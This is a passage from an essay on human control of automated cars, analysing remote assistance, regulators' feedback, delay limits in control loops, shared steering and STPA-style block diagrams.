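Waymo's change was an ordinary software update. A recall, like the one by Mercedes-Benz, adds a formal notice to the regulator. Waymo also recalled its software in December 2025, because its cars had passed stopped school buses. The NTSB's finding about the remote agent suggests that new software may not be enough to solve that problem. If the car stops correctly and the agent then gives it the wrong answer, the correction has to change the agent's training or the question on her screen.

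### What can regulators see?

A slow loop needs measurements, which regulators mostly get from companies. In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Crash reports work well for collisions, but they would miss a car that waits five minutes at a dark junction, or one that passes a school bus without hitting anybody.

All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often remote staff intervene. Aurora probably has this information because, according to its reply, it records every remote assistance session, links it to the specialist who handled it and reviews the recordings to improve its product. When the senator asked about crashes and near misses in which remote assistance had played a part, Aurora neither listed any nor said that there were none, and repeated that its specialists do not operate the trucks.

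In defense of keeping the rates private, May Mobility, another of the seven, told the senator that companies measure remote assistance differently, so comparing their figures could mislead people. This is a fair objection to ranking them, but it is also a good reason for a regulator to make the figures comparable by defining what counts as a request, an answer and a delay.

Regulators also lack a reference. Senator Edward J. Markey's report found no federal standards for remote assistance, so each company decides how slow a connection may be. Even with perfect data, a regulator could not judge whether a median wait of 20 seconds was too long without a standard for acceptable waits. Markey's office has asked NHTSA to investigate and says he is working on legislation.

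### Is it control if it comes after the event?

The 2021 paper on platoons uses the term "distal control" for what planners, road authorities and society do. Calvert supports this view with Ekelhof's work on the military, where decisions are spread over so many people that human control does not need a direct link to the weapon.

One objection is that much of this influence arrives too late. A software change announced on 23 December could not have moved a car that was blocking an ambulance on 20 December. Someone who reads about a failure afterwards and prevents the next one has learned from the first, but she does not seem to have been in control when it happened.

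The objection is right about the individual event, but if it applied to control in general, it would rule out even cruise control. All feedback comes after an error, but cruise control still controls a car's speed because it determines how the speed changes from then on. Similarly, Waymo's engineers can control how the fleet handles power failures from one year to the next without controlling any particular car at a given junction.

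The comparison with cruise control is limited, because losing 3 km/h on a hill harms nobody. A loop that corrected itself only after people had died would still work as a loop, but hardly anyone would be satisfied with that kind of control over traffic. People far from the vehicle therefore have to do much of their work in advance, through feedforward control. The law about school buses, the restriction of automation to certain roads and the decision to stop when uncertain all affect a car before anything has gone wrong.

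Advance decisions cover only the situations that somebody thought of. In the work-zone case, Calvert and colleagues deny that the designers had control over the trucks, because the trucks had left the domain the designers had in mind. This seems too lenient. The designers had decided that a truck at the edge of that domain would ask its driver to take over, even with 1.5 seconds left. They could have made the platoon slow down and open its gaps before every work zone. They controlled the policy that made the swerve so dangerous, even though they did not control the trucks when it happened, and they could share responsibility for it, as Tesla did for the crash in Key Largo.

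Influence, whenever it occurs, is also not enough for meaningful human control. Society influences cars through its norms, but only particular people, such as an engineer or an official, can meet the tracing condition. Waymo's engineers are in a position to meet it for power failures because they have the records and can change the software. NHTSA's officials had what they needed to meet it for the video games, since anyone could see what was on the screen. But if the officials know no more about remote assistance than the companies told the senator, they can't yet judge how much the cars depend on it, and so can hardly answer for having allowed it.

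## What does a block diagram show that a description in words misses, and what does it hide?

Someone can write that "regulators have distal control over automated cars" without mentioning how regulators learn what the cars do. A block diagram has boxes for whoever or whatever acts and arrows for what passes between them. An engineer who draws the regulators this way has to decide whether an arrow leads back to them, what it carries and how long that takes to arrive. These decisions can expose faults that are easy to overlook in prose, four of which matter for automated driving. The driving examples and arithmetic used for these faults are reconstructions, and only the limit on delay comes from the mathematical literature.

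### Corrections that arrive too late

Suppose a driver keeps a car in the middle of its lane by moving it back faster the further it has strayed. Let x be the car's distance from the middle, K the strength of her correction, and τ the time between a deviation and her response to it. The rate at which x changes is then

dx/dt = −K·x(t − τ).

If K is 1 per second and the car was one metre too far left τ seconds ago, it now moves right at one metre per second, regardless of its current position.

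How the car moves next depends on the product Kτ. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, distinguishes three cases. If Kτ is at most 1/e (about 0.37), the car returns smoothly to the middle. If Kτ is between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), the car overshoots and swings from side to side, but the swings die away. Above π/2, the swings grow. Haskovec measures time in units that make K equal to 1, and *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016) gives the same limit in ordinary units, 0 < Kτ < π/2.

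At the limit, the delay is exactly a quarter of a full swing. As the car crosses the middle, the driver is still responding to its furthest point out, so she makes her strongest correction and sends it just as far out on the other side.

| Delay | Strongest correction without swinging | Unstable above | Distance from the middle in a side wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.74 per second | 3.1 per second | 27 centimetres |
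| 10 seconds | 0.037 per second | 0.16 per second | 5.4 metres |
| 14 minutes | 0.00044 per second | 0.0019 per second | 460 metres |

The last column assumes that a steady wind pushes the car sideways at 20 centimetres per second and that the driver uses the correction in the second column. The car settles where the wind and the correction cancel out, 0.2/K metres from the middle of the lane. With a ten-second delay, that distance is more than a lane's width. Correcting more strongly would not keep the car in its lane, because even at the limit of stability it would swing around a point 1.3 metres from the middle, and a car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has only 85 centimetres to spare on each side.

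An operator on Earth who wants to steer a Mars vehicle away from a crater has about as proximal a reason as anyone can have. The delay does not change where that reason falls on Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale, so the scale does not show that she would be unable to keep the vehicle on a road. The scale also counts only the time from her intention to the turn, whereas a feedback loop includes the time the pictures take to come back from Mars. If that takes another 14 minutes, the delay is 28 minutes and both limits halve. She can still choose which hill the vehicle should drive to, as long as a faster loop on board does the steering, and she then has more control through her distal reason than through her proximal one.

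The ten-second row fits a remote operator who takes ten seconds over every correction. It does not describe an ordinary take-over, in which a driver may need ten seconds to take the wheel but then reacts at her normal speed. The equation also simplifies driving. Steering changes a car's direction before it changes its position, which makes the real limit stricter, but a driver who sees a bend coming can act before there is any error.

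In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson lists the sources of delays in a control loop. An actuator may not respond at once, the process may react slowly, and sensors may report only at intervals. The description "the driver can intervene" gives no time for any of these delays, and neither does a block diagram unless somebody writes a time on each arrow.

### Arrows that never return

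Leveson's account of the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* shows how much can depend on a return path. Hot gas escaped past the rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a tiny gap in a rocket joint. Data from earlier flights showed that the rings were eroding, and engineers had worried about how they behaved in cold weather. Some people had long known that the second ring was not a true backup, but nobody had entered this in the database at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, and those who decided to launch did not know it.

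A road designer could be in a similar position. Suppose some cars' cameras misread her lane markings at an exit on wet evenings. The cars' makers notice and change their software but never tell her, so she goes on using the same markings at other exits. It is true that she "influences automated cars through the infrastructure", but a diagram would also show that she gets no feedback, because an arrow leaves her box and none comes back.

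Whoever sets a reference does not always need to see every outcome. A parliament that bans overtaking on certain roads can leave monitoring to the police and the courts, and a fuller diagram would show the feedback path through them. The arrangement fails when information about outcomes never reaches anyone who can change the reference.

### Two references for one steering wheel

Suppose a wreck lies straight ahead, and the driver and the automation both aim to avoid it. They agree about the goal, but she starts to pass it on the left and the automation on the right. Under haptic shared control, each pushes the wheel in proportion to how far the car is from where they want it:

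T = k_d·(r_d − y) + k_a·(r_a − y).

Here y is the car's position, r_d and r_a are the positions that the driver and the automation aim for, and k_d and k_a are the strengths with which they push. In this simple model, the car settles where the two forces cancel out:

y = (k_d·r_d + k_a·r_a)/(k_d + k_a).

If the driver and the automation push equally hard, but one aims two metres left and the other two metres right, y is 0 and the car hits the wreck, even though both loops have worked as designed. A sensor on the steering wheel would detect a strong conflict in torque, but perhaps too late to help.

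The same averaging is harmless when the two parties disagree by ten centimetres about the car's position in the lane, but dangerous when they have chosen different manoeuvres. They therefore have to agree on a manoeuvre before either acts. The proximity scale would not reveal this problem, because it would class both references as close to the car's behaviour and both parties' aim as safety.

### Loops that run at the same speed

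Adaptive cruise control needs an inner loop for speed that works faster than the outer loop for the gap. A short calculation shows how much faster. Let g be the amount by which the gap is too long, K_o the strength of the outer loop and K_i the strength of the inner one. If each corrects in proportion to its error and neither has a delay, together they give

d²g/dt² + K_i·dg/dt + K_i·K_o·g = 0.

This is the equation of a damped spring. It settles without overshooting only if K_i is at least four times K_o. Suppose the gap is ten metres too long and the car in front keeps a steady speed. If K_i is four times K_o, the car closes to the correct gap and stays there. If the two are equal, it gets 1.6 metres too close before dropping back. If K_o, the outer gain, is four times K_i, it gets 4.4 metres too close and takes several more swings to settle.

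People may disturb each other in a similar way, although this is a conjecture. If a driver needs a few months to learn which junctions her car handles badly, and the manufacturer changes the software every few weeks in response to what drivers do, her knowledge could always be out of date. If drivers and manufacturers adjust at about the same speed, each is adapting to something the other has already changed. The sentence "Drivers learn from experience, and makers learn from drivers" makes this problem easy to miss because it seems to describe two safeguards.

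### Accidents as problems of control

Leveson developed a method for finding such faults, called STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis). It is based on her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats accidents as the result of inadequate control, whether or not any part has broken. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) divides STPA into four steps. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, draw the control structure, look for control actions that would be unsafe, and work out how each could happen.

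The method depends on a distinction between reliability and safety. A gun is as reliable in a crowded shopping mall as in an empty desert, but firing it is safe only in the desert. The speed controller in the car near Williston was also reliable, since it held 74 mph until the crash.

Leveson says a controller needs a goal, a way to act on the system, a way to observe its state, and a model of it. In STPA, this model is called the process model and consists of the controller's beliefs about what it controls. Every controller in the diagram, human or machine, has one, as *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) explains. Many accidents happen because the model is wrong. The Mars Polar Lander's software mistook sensor noise for a landing and shut down the engines during the descent. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left port believing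 that the car deck doors were shut.

A process model comes close to the first half of tracing, understanding the system, but one does not guarantee the other. The captain may have known very well what his ship could do, and what water on the car deck would do to it, while being wrong about the doors that day. An engineer may understand a car's braking thoroughly without knowing where any particular car is. Software can have a process model, as the lander did, although it can never meet the tracing condition. Nothing in a process model corresponds to the second half of tracing, accepting responsibility.

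One application to automated driving, *A risk model and analysis method for the psychological safety* (2024), has three levels: the driver, the automated driving system and the vehicle. The driver sends the automation a goal, need or intention. The automation does the strategic, tactical and operational work and returns warnings and other information, from which the driver forms beliefs about the system. The model describes the driver in unusual detail, dividing awareness of the situation into perceiving, understanding and predicting, and adding a psychological state. An analyst can use it to ask what a driver will believe if the car's sensors miss a lorry and no warning comes.

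The study also assigns "responsibilities" to both the driver and the automation, but it uses the word to mean tasks, such as monitoring the road, so software can have them. Someone who moves from an STPA diagram to a discussion of blame could easily miss the change of meaning. The three levels also don't include legislators or road authorities. Analysts can add them in STPA, but a diagram that stops at the driver can't show whether the car tracks anyone else's reasons.

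Analysts may set aside a human source of danger even when a diagram reveals it. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German study of hazards that arise without a malfunction, drew the control structure of a Level 4 vehicle. The structure showed that remote operation could be an important source of unsafe control actions. The researchers excluded human errors because remote operation raises special problems, and concentrated on the vehicle's surroundings. That is a legitimate choice for one study, but anyone interested in human control would have to examine the errors it excluded.

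Leveson's kind of diagram is also not the obvious choice for investigating crashes. In *Models and methods for collision analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2019) compared several methods on the Uber crash in Arizona, including a version of STAMP for analysing past accidents (RAC Foundation edition). They recommended AcciMap and an Actor Map instead. An AcciMap arranges the causes of an accident in layers from government down to equipment, and an Actor Map places the people and organisations involved in similar layers. An Actor Map may be the better starting point for tracing because it begins with who was involved, but it has no feedback loops in which to look for delays.

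### Drivers and automation as partners

Another family of diagrams comes from research on shared and cooperative control. Frank Flemisch, David Abbink and others argued in 2016 that shared control is the "sharp end" of cooperation, where the driver and the automation both act directly on the car's movements, for example through the steering wheel. At the "blunt end", they can cooperate on a route or a manoeuvre without steering together.

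*Joint Decision Making and Cooperative Driver-Vehicle Interaction during Critical Driving Situations* (Altendorf, Weßel and colleagues, 2016) uses four layers: navigation, manoeuvre planning, trajectory planning, and control. This splits Michon's tactical level into two, one for deciding to pass the wreck on the left and one for choosing the exact path. At every layer, the driver and the automation each perceive the situation, decide and act, and they can do so at the same time.

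This extra detail helps when one steering wheel has two references. Altendorf and colleagues compare arbitration to a fast negotiation rather than a switch from one party to the other. Separate arbitration units deal with manoeuvres, trajectories and control. The driver and the automation would therefore agree on left or right in the manoeuvre unit before blending their forces on the wheel. Whether they can finish negotiating before they reach the wreck again depends on delay.

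Altendorf and colleagues also want the driver and the automation each to be able to do the whole driving task alone, even when the automation is only assisting. This would close many control gaps, because if one failed, the other could continue. But it is a demanding requirement for a Level 2 car, or for a driver who has been reading.

Guo, Sentouh and colleagues (2019), in *Driver–vehicle cooperation*, build a similar hierarchy on the architecture of existing automated driving systems. They point out that the planning levels used in robotics correspond to models of how people think and control things. Engineers can therefore feed a driver's choice of manoeuvre into the software at the level where the software makes the same kind of choice.

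These schemes show how two parties share one task better than the proximity scale does, but they are worse at including anyone else. In Altendorf and colleagues' framework, joint decisions rely on goals and norms that the driver and the automation share. Altendorf and colleagues accept that the underlying values may differ and lead to conflict. But the automation's values came from designers and legislators, who have no box in the diagram. If the driver wants to cross a double yellow line and the automation resists, her disagreement is with a regulator, and the automation cannot explain why the line is there.

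### What the boxes and arrows leave out

A feedback loop treats any difference between its reference and its measurement as an error to remove, and changing either one can remove it. Suppose passengers complain that a robotaxi brakes too sharply. The company could soften the braking, or it could display a message calling sharp braking normal until people stopped expecting anything else. Either would reduce the difference between what passengers want and what they get, but only softer braking responds to their reasons for complaining.

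A set-point also stays the same until somebody changes it, even if the reason for it has lapsed. A father might tell his car to hurry because he has to collect his daughter from school, not knowing that her grandmother has already collected her. In Veluwenkamp's normative sense he no longer has that reason to hurry, but the car's set-point hasn't changed. No arrow in the loop carries the information that the girl has been collected, and an engineer could not add an arrow for every fact that might matter.

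Norms are even harder to diagram, because each arrow needs a box at its start. For a speed limit, the box can contain the authority that set it. But drivers in a town might take turns where two lanes merge, following a norm that nobody issued, that some drivers ignore, and that might be gone in ten years. A box labelled "society" shows a single source for this norm and hides the disagreement within society. Calvert and Mecacci call normative notions "intersubjective at best" and think it unlikely that anyone could find absolute numbers for them that stay the same over time. Automated cars may even change the norm. If they always give way, other drivers may stop taking turns, and then the control loop's reference depends partly on its output.

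The arrows in a block diagram represent signals, and responsibility does not transfer the way a signal does. A signal can give a driver control of the steering in a fraction of a second, but a designer who allowed 1.5 seconds' warning is still responsible for that decision afterwards. Responsibility also need not add up to a fixed total, since two people who could each have prevented a crash may both be fully to blame. Altendorf and colleagues warn that control may be distributed differently from responsibility or authority, and that the usual levels of automation combine them for simplicity. A separate diagram for each of the three would be an improvement.

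Dividing a diagram into levels can also hide how lower levels affect higher ones. In a diagram of a car that keeps its own lane, the automation takes over a task at the lowest, operational level and leaves the driver's choices at the highest, strategic level unchanged. But a tired woman may decide to drive home instead of taking the train because her car can keep its lane. Leveson reports that Rasmussen observed something similar in nuclear power, where people adapted to local safety improvements in unexpected ways that cancelled them out.

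The levels are also connected through the driver's limited attention. Altendorf and colleagues note that a driver may be unable to look at the navigation screen and check her blind spot at the same time. The first task is strategic and the second tactical, but both need her eyes. A diagram that stacks the loops and gives each level separate arrows would suggest that she can do both at once.

### Locating a gap without measuring it

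One reply to these objections is that a diagram can be useful without representing everything accurately. An electrician can use a wiring plan to find an unconnected lamp, even though the plan does not measure current. Similarly, a diagram of an automated car can show that no information reaches a regulator, even if it does not measure her understanding. The table is a reconstruction that combines Leveson's four conditions, applied to people from earlier cases, with a fifth column for the second half of tracing.

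| Person | Goal | Way to act | Model of the system | View of the outcome | Accepts responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver near Williston | Arrive safely | Wheel and brake | Probably too optimistic | Road visible, but he was not watching | Unknown |
| Following truck driver at the work zone | Stay out of it | 1.5 seconds to take over | Perhaps wrong about who changes lanes | Blocked by the truck ahead | Unknown |
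| Remote agent and the school bus | Presumably to protect the children | Advice to the car | Unknown | Wrong, for unknown reasons | Unknown |
| Federal regulators of remote assistance | No standard yet | Investigations and recalls | Limited to what companies disclose | Crash reports, but no intervention rates | Unknown |

The weakest entry differs in each row, and so does the remedy. A camera that watches the driver's eyes might have helped near Williston but would do nothing for the truck driver, who needed an earlier warning. The regulators need figures and a standard to compare them with. The phrase "a human in control" would have described all these people. A list in words could make the same distinctions as the table, but with a fixed set of boxes, somebody has to fill them in or leave them visibly empty.

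The last column is empty because the public accounts mostly describe what people did and saw, and rarely what they thought they would have to answer for. Some of these people may still have accepted responsibility. Investigators would have to ask them to find out, and they can't ask the Williston driver, who is dead.

A diagram is better evidence that a condition is missing than that it is present. If the diagram is accurate and no arrow reaches the regulators, they lack feedback, but an arrow that does reach them may represent a signal with no useful information, like the one from the Williston car's steering wheel. Someone still has to test the signal each arrow represents, for example by measuring how often a driver who touches the wheel is also watching the road.

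A block diagram also can't show gaps involving people or systems it leaves out. Before the San Francisco power failure, an engineer could have drawn the passenger, the car, the remote agent and Waymo, with times and return paths for every arrow, and still have left out the emergency crews who had to get blocked cars out of their way.
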